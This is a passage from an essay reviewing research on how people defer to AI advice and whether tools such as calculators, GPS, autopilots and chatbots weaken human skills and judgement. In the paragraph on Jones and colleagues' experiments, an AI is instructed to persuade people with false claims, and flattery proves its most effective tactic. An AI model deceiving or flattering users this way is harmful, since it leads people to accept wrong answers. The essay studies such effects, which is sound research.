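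They are less clear about who has the final say. They say that in co-regulation neither party fully controls what the joint system concludes, which is hard to reconcile with leaving normative judgement to the human. soycarts (2025), in *Unionists vs. Separatists*, goes further, arguing that we should blend our objectives with AI's. Someone who did this would no longer meet the first of the five conditions, because the standard would not be hers alone. Rosenberg (2026), a virtual reality pioneer, takes nearly the opposite view, that AI systems are influential outsiders their users don't control. That seems more accurate for a commercial assistant, because the company can change it without asking Ruth.

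Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using the mutual information between a person's decisions and an AI's, meaning how well we can predict one from the other, to measure how closely the two are joined. This measure wouldn't distinguish fusion from competence. Two good pharmacists working in separate rooms will make many of the same decisions about prescriptions, even though each is still thinking for themselves.

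### Who answers for the result?

Telakivi and colleagues consider how an "AI-extender", a device that performs part of its user's thinking, affects the user's moral responsibility. On the account they adopt, a moral agent can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that deliberation. They imagine devices that help or harm these capacities. Riku can't recognise other people's emotions, so he often doesn't notice when he has upset someone. A helmet that detects emotions lets him take them into account, and he becomes responsible for his behaviour in situations where it would have been unfair to blame him before. Reko gets an AI assistant to organise his crowded days, but eventually it makes his choices for him, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he is no longer fully in control of them.

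Riku is a problem for the fifth condition because he does badly without the helmet, but with it he is more of a judge than he was before. So poor unaided performance can't show that someone isn't judging while they have the AI. Telakivi and colleagues also describe a taxi driver who navigates expertly with an app and can hardly find her way without one. She depends on her device as much as Riku does, but the app chooses her route, while Riku only learns from the helmet how people feel and still has to decide what to do about it. It seems better to require that a person can reconsider a conclusion, and to treat unaided performance as a measure of what she would lose without the AI.

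Riku's helmet and Reko's assistant are both devices coupled to a person, but many people will want to count the helmet as part of Riku and the assistant as something outside Reko that interferes with him. Telakivi and colleagues suggest deciding such cases one at a time, by asking which capacities make someone a moral agent. The danger is that we will count a device as part of a person only when we approve of its effects. They note that the main open questions about responsibility remain the same however we classify the device.

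Reko may still be responsible for what he does on the assistant's advice. If it advises him to break a promise to an old friend and he does, the friend can reasonably complain that he chose to use the assistant. Telakivi and colleagues think his responsibility depends partly on whether he adopted the device knowing the risks, and that in some cases the designer is responsible. A hospital could likewise hold Ruth responsible for a prescription she approved only because an AI had approved it. People can therefore be responsible for a result without having judged it, which is why the third condition also requires that they can give reasons.

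Reko would probably recover his lost abilities if he stopped using the assistant. But Telakivi and colleagues warn that such devices can be addictive, and that the abilities people hand over may deteriorate. So by the time he wants to stop, he may find it hard to plan a week without it.

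## Do people still judge when an AI gives them an answer?

Reko is an invented case, but psychologists were studying real people who defer to machines long before chatbots. In 1996 Mosier and Skitka wrote about *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. Ruth would show it if she changed a prescription because her pharmacy's software warned of a drug interaction that doesn't exist, or if she missed a real interaction because no warning appeared. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people relied less blindly on automated aids when they had to account for their own accuracy. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 paper connects the bias with complacency, in which people check an aid less closely as they come to trust it. Unlike a simple alarm, a chatbot also gives reasons, and a plausible reason may make a wrong answer harder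 to reject.

### Seven puzzles and an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint that reports three experiments with 1,372 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and took their puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

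In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult an assistant that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. People who had the assistant ignored it altogether on nearly half the puzzles.

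People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the assistant got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. These figures include the puzzles on which they never opened the chat. When they did consult it, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

They were also more confident, rating themselves at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points higher than the people who worked alone. Some of that extra confidence was justified, because the assistant was right about half the time and people who had it were slightly more accurate overall, averaging about 51 per cent. But their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy, and it didn't fall significantly among those given more faulty answers.

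In the second experiment, 228 of 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the assistant, they were right 32.6 per cent of the time, compared with 46.9 per cent for people with no time limit. Among those who used the assistant at least twice, the hurried participants were right 71.3 per cent of the time when it was correct and 12.1 per cent when it was faulty. So correct answers from the assistant more than offset the effect of the time limit, but faulty ones made hurried people much less accurate than they were without it.

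The third experiment gave 238 of its 450 participants reasons to be careful. They earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of all advice.

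This is encouraging, but the money and feedback also improved people's reasoning without the assistant, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent correct. When the assistant was faulty, the participants given money and feedback got 45.5 per cent right, about 19 points below their unaided score. The others got 30.7 per cent, about 12 points below theirs. The unaided scores come from only one puzzle per person, so the difference between 19 and 12 may not mean much, but there is no sign that careful people lost less with a faulty assistant. Because Shaw and Nave offered money and feedback together, we can't tell which of the two made people more careful.

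### How well did people tell right answers from wrong ones?

In the first experiment, discrimination was 12.9 percentage points (92.7 minus 79.8). But a difference between percentages can mislead, because a 13-point gap takes more skill near the top of the scale than in the middle. Psychologists therefore often use *d-prime*, a measure from signal detection theory.

Suppose each answer strikes Ruth as more or less convincing. Right answers convince her more on average, but there is a lot of overlap, and she accepts anything that seems convincing enough. D-prime is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong answer on this scale of convincingness, measured in standard deviations. If z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, then:

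d-prime = z(92.7%) − z(79.8%) = 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62

A d-prime of zero would mean that people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. With a d-prime of 0.62, someone who saw one right answer and one wrong answer would pick the right one about 67 per cent of the time, and guessing would get her to 50. The same calculation for all three experiments gives:

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (points) | d-prime |
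|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 | −0.14 |
| Experiment 3, no money or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 3, money and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 | 1.22 |

These values are rough, since they pool people who may have used the assistant very differently. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit made people less selective, so the negative figure isn't good evidence that hurried people preferred wrong answers. The last two rows are more informative because they show that people who had something to gain and could see their mistakes were far better at telling good advice from bad. The poor discrimination elsewhere therefore wasn't a fixed limit on what people could do.

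People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice in both of the first two experiments. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three, people were less likely to follow it if they had higher fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute test, or a greater "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. But neither trait predicted who would follow the assistant in the second experiment. Intelligence may help simply because someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can reject an answer of 10 without being especially independent-minded.

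Other people avoided the problem by hardly using the assistant. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never, and they did about as well as people do without AI.

### Following an answer isn't always surrender

Shaw and Nave count a person as surrendering whenever she consults the assistant and then gives its wrong answer. By this measure, people surrendered 73.2 per cent of the times they consulted a faulty assistant. But the faulty answer was always the one that people tend to give unaided. If Ruth already thinks the ball costs 10 cents, asks the assistant and gets the same answer, she counts as having surrendered even though the AI didn't change her mind.

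The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a cleaner measure, because it compares people who had a faulty assistant with people who had none. That is a loss of 14.3 points across all the faulty puzzles, but participants consulted the assistant on only 52.8 per cent of them. If having the assistant made no difference when people didn't consult it, the whole loss comes from the puzzles on which they did, or about 27 points on those puzzles (14.3 / 0.528). So for every 100 times that people consulted a faulty assistant, they followed it about 80 times but lost only about 27 correct answers. In most of the other cases in which they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway. Some may have thought hard and made the usual mistake, and others may not have thought at all.

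People can also use their judgement and still be persuaded by a bad argument. The assistant explained its answers, and some participants may have weighed the explanations and been convinced. Shaw and Nave define surrender as adopting an answer with minimal scrutiny, but the follow rate measures only how often participants adopted the assistant's answers, not how carefully they scrutinised them. Shaw and Nave would have learned more by asking participants to raise a new objection with the chat closed.

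Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their puzzles test one specific form of reasoning, and that in everyday life people use AI repeatedly and have time to learn from its errors. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the school where both work, presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people. They may be, but few decisions at work involve a single tempting wrong answer and an assistant secretly instructed to recommend it.

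### Giving up "I don't know"

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, success meant getting the answer right. But good judgement sometimes means declining to answer, and *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

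Marcoccia and colleagues chose these questions so that the AI would be wrong. The questions ask about details that rarely appear in the online text language models learn from, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always gave a made-up answer. The three newer models they tried answered many of the same questions correctly, but none could name the car Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

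In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, while people who could ask it for advice declined only 3 per cent of the time. The rate without AI varied a good deal between experiments, and was only 17 per cent in the one that also asked people how confident they were. But without incentives, access to AI always brought the rate down to 6 per cent or less. It made little difference whether people asked for the advice or it appeared automatically beside the question, as AI summaries now do in search results.

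Across the pooled experiments in which nobody had money at stake, accuracy was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. One experiment measured confidence, which rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. The fall in accuracy means that some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. If people had turned to the AI only when they had no idea, its bad advice would have replaced blanks and failed guesses, and the number of right answers would have stayed about the same.

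Three of the experiments also tested incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked for advice a little less often when they had the choice, and their accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI access changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity for it. But even with money at stake, people who had AI declined at most 8 per cent of the time. Based on the averages from the first of these experiments, a person would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

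Under these rules, answering is the better choice whenever you are more likely to be right than wrong. Participants with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, so answering made sense given that confidence, but their confidence was too high.

It is less clear whether the mistake was unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues say that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who has had hundreds of good answers about films from chatbots has some reason to expect another. The experiments do show that people extend this trust to obscure details, where they might have suspected that an AI would know no more than they did.

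### Do people notice that an AI keeps getting things wrong?

If people follow bad advice only because they reasonably expect it to be good, they should stop once the AI proves unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. They are the closest independent test of Shaw and Nave's work, which no one seems to have directly replicated as of November 2026.

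Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an AI that argued for a particular answer. The AI's first four answers were all correct for some people, half correct for others and all wrong for the rest. Across the experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the AI with four correct answers 67 per cent of the time and the one with four wrong answers 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the AI with four correct answers persuaded people 38 per cent of the time and the one with four wrong answers 48 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive without feedback, and don't treat the difference as a real preference for bad advice.

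Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, participants who had just seen the AI make four errors in a row still switched to its answer on the fifth question 61 per cent of the time. They had been unsure of that question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. But afterwards the same group rated the AI as often wrong, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. It seems that people can know a source is bad and still find its next argument convincing, much as Nguyen's psychologist Esi keeps trusting the memory she has doubts about.

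This was a harder test than ordinary use, because Jones and colleagues told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things. The AI persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83 per cent against 65 per cent). Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with successful persuasion. As in Shaw and Nave's pooled results, people with a high need for cognition resisted best.

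Feedback this fast and clear is rare outside a laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI about things they don't already know, and that the results of career or financial advice may come late and have many causes, as they would if Ruth took the job.

### When the AI is usually right

In all these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a good AI system normally is. Deferring to a source that is usually reliable can be rational, and Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Suppose an assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and Ruth accepts 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones, as people did in the first experiment. She would choose correctly between accepting and rejecting about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if she accepted everything. She is so poor at telling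 right answers from wrong ones that trying to pick out the errors makes her choices less accurate.

In experiments where the AI's error rate is more realistic, people often defer to it too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. People switched only 34 per cent of the time when it correctly disagreed with their first answer, and kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time when it wrongly disagreed.

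This looks like the opposite of surrender, and it made people less accurate than if they had always switched to the AI's answer. The AI disagreed with the person in 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. Someone who always switched would therefore have got 21 of the 34 right, and someone who never switched would have got 13. At the rates that Berger and colleagues report, people got between 17 and 18 right.

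People in these datasets were about as poor at telling good advice from bad as Shaw and Nave's participants. They followed 34 per cent of the AI's correct objections and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, which gives a d-prime of about 0.43, compared with 0.62 for Shaw and Nave. The comparison is loose because Berger and colleagues' figures cover only disagreements, while Shaw and Nave's include cases where the person and the assistant may have agreed all along. But the large difference between the two sets of results seems to come much more from how readily people followed the AI than from how well they could judge it.

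Several things could explain that difference. The people in Berger and colleagues' comparison already had an answer when the AI disagreed, and people tend to stick with their first answer. Some were specialists, such as dermatologists and experienced endoscopists. Much of the advice was only a verdict or a probability, without a chatbot's fluent explanation. None of the experiments varied all of these things at once, so it isn't clear which matters most.

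Explanations don't always make people more gullible. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. They did best when a language model explained the AI's answers, agreeing with 89.2 per cent of the right ones but correcting only 47.5 per cent of the wrong ones. This was the only form of help that made people more accurate than the AI alone, so they must have added some judgement of their own.

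The case for deferring also depends on knowing where the AI is reliable. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) accepts that deference can be useful, but warns that people often take success at one task as evidence of broader competence. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants couldn't tell an AI that was always right from one that was always wrong. Ruth may therefore not notice when an assistant that gives good advice about pensions gives her bad advice about employment law.

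## Did calculators, search engines and navigation aids weaken their users?

Shaw and Nave, like Jones and colleagues, tested people who still had access to the AI. Someone who relies on a tool for years might also get worse at working without it. Chatbots are too new for anyone to have followed their users for decades, but people have had pocket calculators since the 1970s, and pilots have had autopilots for even longer.

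Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed the research on older tools in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016). They count even tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture as offloading. Margondai and colleagues summarise the basic finding, which is that offloading improves performance straight away but weakens unaided memory and skill for whatever the person has offloaded. For example, someone who saves her sister's new address in her phone can post a parcel correctly this week, but next month she may not know the address without looking.

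People also decide what to offload based partly on mistaken views of their own ability. They set reminders they don't need when they underrate their memory, and miss appointments when they overrate it. So a person's choice to offload a task is only weak evidence that it was the right choice.

In *Offloading Information to an External Store*, Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020) had people write down lists of words. Some expected to have their lists when recalling the words, and others knew they wouldn't. Those who had counted on having the lists recalled fewer of the words. They also more often recalled a word that fit the list but wasn't on it, as if they remembered the list's theme but not its details. But someone who doesn't bother to learn one list can still learn the next, so the result is little evidence either way on whether memory itself gets weaker. In a 2016 press release that Technology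 Networks reprinted, Risko said there wasn't yet much research on the long-term effects.

### Calculators in school

In 1986, Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies comparing classes that used calculators with classes that didn't. In almost every school year, students of average ability who used calculators did better at both computation and problem-solving than those who didn't, even though students in many of the studies took the exam without calculators. The exception was the fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten. Average students in that grade who hadn't used calculators did slightly better at computation, though those who had were still better at problem-solving.

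Ellington pooled 54 studies in 2003 and found that skills improved when students had calculators in both lessons and tests. When tests excluded calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had held students back. The US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) interprets the research the same way in *Calculator Use*, and adds that calculators improve students' understanding of mathematical concepts.

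This is good evidence that a tool needn't weaken its users. However, the studies tested calculators combined with mathematics lessons, and they measured whether children acquire a skill rather than whether adults lose one. Someone who learned long division at ten and hasn't done any for thirty years may well be bad at it now, and a classroom study wouldn't detect that. The fourth-grade result is small, but it's what we would expect if a calculator does most harm while a child is still learning the operation it performs.

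### Search engines and saved facts

The best-known study of search engines offers weaker evidence. In 2011 Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that people who typed trivia into a computer remembered less of it if they believed the computer would save it than if they believed it would erase it. In another experiment, people answered hard questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. They were slower when the word related to computers, which Sparrow and colleagues took as a sign that people were already thinking about looking up the answers.

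The Social Sciences Replication Project repeated the colour-naming experiment in 2018 and didn't find the effect. Margondai and colleagues report that parts of the 2011 study have failed to replicate more than once, and they cite it only for its historical importance. But the colour-naming experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of Google. Lu, Kelly and Risko's experiment supports a separate claim, that people remember less of what they expect to find again, and that evidence doesn't depend on Sparrow and colleagues' work.

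Searching also seems to be habit-forming. *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*, a popular report, describes an experiment in which one group could use Google to answer difficult trivia questions and another had to use memory. Both groups then got easier questions and could choose how to answer them. People who had searched before were more likely to search again, and 30 per cent of them didn't try to answer even one of the easy questions from memory. They probably didn't lose the ability to remember in one session. Sam Gilbert distinguishes the incentive to use a faculty from the capacity to use it, and here the incentive seems to have changed, though someone who never tries to remember won't get any practice at it.

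### Drivers who follow the arrow

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) looked for a longer-lasting loss. They tested 50 young adults who drove at least four days a week in Montreal and asked how many hours each had used satellite navigation in their lifetime.

In one test, the drivers explored a virtual maze with twelve paths, arranged in pairs, leading out into a landscape of mountains and pyramids. One path in each pair led to an object. A driver could learn where the objects lay in relation to the landscape, or could just learn to turn left on seeing the pyramids, which is roughly like following a satnav. Dahmani and Bohbot then put the paths into new pairs. Drivers who had learned the layout could still find the objects, but those who had learned only the turns tended to choose the wrong path.

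Drivers with more hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first trial with the new pairs. The correlation was −0.22, so GPS use accounted for about 5 per cent (0.22²) of the variation between drivers. Heavier GPS users also noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps.

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 drivers back, but only 13 came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime declined more steeply on three of eleven measures. The strongest correlation was −0.68, with a confidence interval from −0.91 to −0.10, so the real relationship could be very strong or very weak.

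Poor navigators might use GPS more to begin with. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that heavier users didn't rate their sense of direction any lower than other drivers did. But in the same study, drivers who rated their sense of direction highly did somewhat worse with the new pairs of paths, so these ratings are a poor guide to spatial memory. Some drivers may have used GPS more because their spatial memory was already weak, even if they didn't think of themselves as bad at finding their way.

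Larger bodies of evidence show the same pattern, but more weakly. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and pooled the figures from 18. GPS use went with poorer knowledge of the surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and a lower self-rated sense of direction (−0.25), but was not reliably related to how well people found their way (0.07). They judged that 69 per cent of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias. All five studies that asked people about their GPS habits found that greater use went with poorer knowledge of the surroundings. Of the six that gave people a GPS and compared them with others, two found that it helped this knowledge, two that it hurt and two that it made no difference.

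Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, tested 822 Americans with a mobile game whose scores predict how well people find their way in real places, and found no significant link between scores and reliance on GPS. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that older people who relied more on GPS had less confidence in their sense of direction but did no worse on objective tests. One explanation it offers is that these drivers developed their sense of direction before GPS became common. If that is right, the results may not apply to people who have never navigated without GPS.

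### Pilots who still fly well but lose track

Cockpit automation does more than a satnav because it can fly the aircraft as well as locate it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. For each phase of flight, the researchers counted the tasks on which a pilot strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

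The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with the mental side of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of where the aircraft is takes "flat-out intellectual work". He and his colleagues concluded that retaining these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. If two pilots use the same autopilot for the same number of hours, the one who keeps working out what it should do next might lose much less skill.

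Other studies are less reassuring about hand-flying itself. Haslbeck and Hörmann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. The amount of practice they got predicted their fine control better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance on all five fell below the standard for an American airline transport certificate. A single test can't show how far anyone's skills had declined. But the pilots believed they were still highly skilled, a mistake that could lead them to skip the practice they need.

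These findings don't directly contradict Casner's, because a pilot's manual skills may decline less than their mental picture of the flight but still decline. They do mean that the division between durable physical skills and fragile mental ones is less clear than people who cite only Casner sometimes suggest.

### Does generative AI break the pattern?

Where these tools did weaken people, the losses were narrow, and mostly in abilities the users had stopped practising. No one has shown that drivers who follow a satnav become worse at understanding an argument. The 13 drivers who returned to Dahmani and Bohbot's laboratory scored about the same as before on tests of verbal memory and non-verbal intelligence, though 13 people is too few to rule out a small decline. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults.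 Those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that devices cause general mental decline, though it doesn't show that technology protects people, because those whose minds are failing may stop using it.

Optimists about AI can therefore point out that people have feared that one tool after another would weaken its users, at least since Plato wrote about writing, and that general decline has never followed. If a warning has been wrong that many times, we have some reason to discount it when we hear it again.

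That reason is weaker than it looks, though. The warnings were partly right, since people probably do know fewer addresses by heart and notice fewer landmarks. Schools also kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, perhaps partly because people were worried. If so, the classroom studies show that a tool is harmless when someone makes sure its users still learn the skill, but not that we could have ignored the worry.

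Margondai and colleagues argue that earlier tools stored information and did calculations but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI composes them too and adapts to its user. They draw on Hernández-Orallo and Vold, who warned in 2019 that such tools may weaken their users' own abilities, make them dependent and be used to manipulate them. AI can also take over evaluation. A calculator can convert Ruth's pension into comparable figures, but it can't tell her whether the money is worth giving up her patients for. The chatbot gave her that kind of judgement on the evening with the offer letter.

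Evaluation matters more than long division because people use it to check everything else. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that a £3,000 bill for a week's groceries must be wrong. If Ruth became worse at weighing reasons, she would be worse at spotting bad answers and at judging whether to trust the AI in the first place. This could happen even if AI follows the same pattern as earlier tools. If abilities weaken when people stop using them, then people who stop weighing reasons would get worse at it, and they would lose a broader ability than long division.

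This argument faces two difficulties. First, earlier tools also did some evaluating. A satnav chooses the route, and a search engine ranks the pages before anyone reads them. Second, Ruth weighs reasons all day. She can let a chatbot choose her pension and still spend the afternoon deciding whether a doctor's prescription is safe, so she would have to hand over a very large share of her decisions before her judgement went unused. But skill at judging prescriptions may not help her judge job offers, in which case she could lose the ability in one part of her life while keeping it in another. Margondai and colleagues call the claim that AI differs from earlier tools a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support, and they regard the question as open.

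Cockpit automation seems the closest precedent, because it also keeps track of a situation and plans what to do next, the skills Casner and colleagues worried about most. It suggests that a person can lose some judgement about a task while still being good at the rest of it. But airlines know about this risk and can act on it. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend training aimed at manual skills, or moving long-haul crews more often to short flights, where they land more. Pilots also have simulator checks twice a year, but Ruth has no equivalent check of how she decides things without her phone.

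## What can people still do when the AI is taken away?

Researchers can provide the check Ruth lacks by letting people use an AI for a while, then taking it away and testing them. If people do poorly, they may only have missed some practice, like a pianist who listens to a recording instead of warming up before a concert. Or they may have failed to learn something new, or lost a skill they already had, which is called deskilling.

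The difference matters because a pianist who missed a warm-up can recover with half an hour of playing, but a pharmacist who never learned to spot a dangerous dose may not know she lacks that skill. It also affects what researchers have to measure. If people who used AI do worse than people who worked alone, then using it left them worse off than working alone would have, but they may be no worse than they were before. To show deskilling, researchers also need to know how well the same people did beforehand.

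### Fractions with an AI, then without

The most direct test is in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, 354 people each tried 15 fraction problems, and 191 of them could ask GPT-5 for help with the first twelve. The assistant already had every solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. Those 191 then lost access to it without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The people who had had the AI solved 57 per cent of these problems and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent solved and 11 per cent skipped among those who had worked alone throughout.

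That 17-point gap is probably inflated, because Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People with the AI could meet this standard by copying its answers, while the control group had to solve the problems themselves. After this exclusion and an attention check, 120 of the 163 people in the control group remained, compared with 185 of the 191 in the AI group. So the control group lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group kept nearly all of its members. If we put everyone back and assume that those left out would have solved none of the last three problems, both groups score about 55 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that selection alone could have produced the gap.

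Liu and colleagues recognised this problem and designed a second experiment with 667 new people to fix it. Everyone did three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude, which removed about 12 per cent of one group and 13 per cent of the other. They also gave the control group a side panel of worked solutions, which vanished when the AI did, so both groups went through the same disruption. This time, people who had been given the AI solved 71 per cent of the last three problems and the control group solved 77 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

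The third experiment tested reading instead of arithmetic. Participants read pairs of short texts, such as one arguing that video game tournaments aren't sport and another arguing that they are, and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. On those three, people who had used the AI got 76 per cent right and skipped 8 per cent, while the control group got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent. This is the most worrying of the three results, because when Ruth considers a job offer, she does something much closer to weighing one argument against another than to adding fractions. But it comes from the smallest experiment, with 168 people after exclusions.

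These people may not have become less able to do anything. A skipped problem counts as unsolved, and in each experiment the increase in skipping was about half as large as the gap in problems solved. Some people apparently stopped trying, which in Sam Gilbert's terms may be a loss of incentive rather than capacity. Liu and colleagues had told participants that their pay didn't depend on their answers. Money and feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants even without an assistant, so it would be worth knowing how much of the loss would remain if each right answer earned a few cents.

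Missed practice could explain much of the rest. Before the test in the second experiment, the control group had worked through eleven more fraction problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. Anyone who had been copying answers had practised far less. Liu and colleagues' more cautious conclusion is that AI displaces the practice that builds lasting competence, and their results support this better than they support any lasting damage.

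### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people who had had the AI how they had used it. 61 per cent said mainly to get answers, 27 per cent said for hints or clarification, and 12 per cent said they hadn't used it. Their results on the last three problems were very different:

| How people worked | Solved | Skipped | Change in solve rate since the easy problems |
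|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI for answers | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Asked the AI for hints | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Had the AI but didn't use it | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this comparison can't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. Those who wanted answers may have been less interested in fractions from the start. The third row of the table shows that such differences can matter. People who had the AI and ignored it did much the same thing as the control group, yet they solved 12 points more of the problems. Ignoring the AI presumably didn't make them better at fractions, so they must have differed from the control group in some other way.

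Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on the three easy problems, which is some reassurance, but three one-step problems are a crude measure of skill and a worse measure of willingness to work. Even the 11-point fall among those who asked for answers doesn't show that they got worse at fractions, because two of the three problems at the end were harder than those at the start. The people who asked for hints also did no better than the control group, so at best the hints did them no harm.

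Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI might make people give up sooner. Someone who has watched a machine solve problems in seconds may come to feel that a minute is a long time to spend on one. She also gets fewer chances to find out what she can do by herself, so she may underestimate her ability. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either. The first effect would reinforce itself, since each answer from the AI would make the next unaided attempt feel like more effort.

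### Failing to learn something new

An adult who skips a fraction problem on a website has usually learned fractions already, but a student who has an AI do the work may miss the practice they were supposed to learn from. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with about a thousand high-school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without it, but 17 per cent worse on the exam, when nobody had AI.

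Other students in the trial used a GPT-4 tutor designed to give hints without giving away the answer. They did 127 per cent better in practice, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that the tutor largely removed the harm on the exam. This is better evidence than Liu and colleagues' comparison of hints and answers, because the students didn't choose which version they got. The result is less encouraging about learning. Although the tutor more than doubled students' success in practice, they did about as well on the exam as students who had never had it. Teachers who saw only the practice scores would have badly misjudged what their students knew.

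The same can happen to professionals when they have to learn something at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library that lets a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask a GPT-4o assistant, which was able to write the whole solution. Then they all took a quiz without AI.

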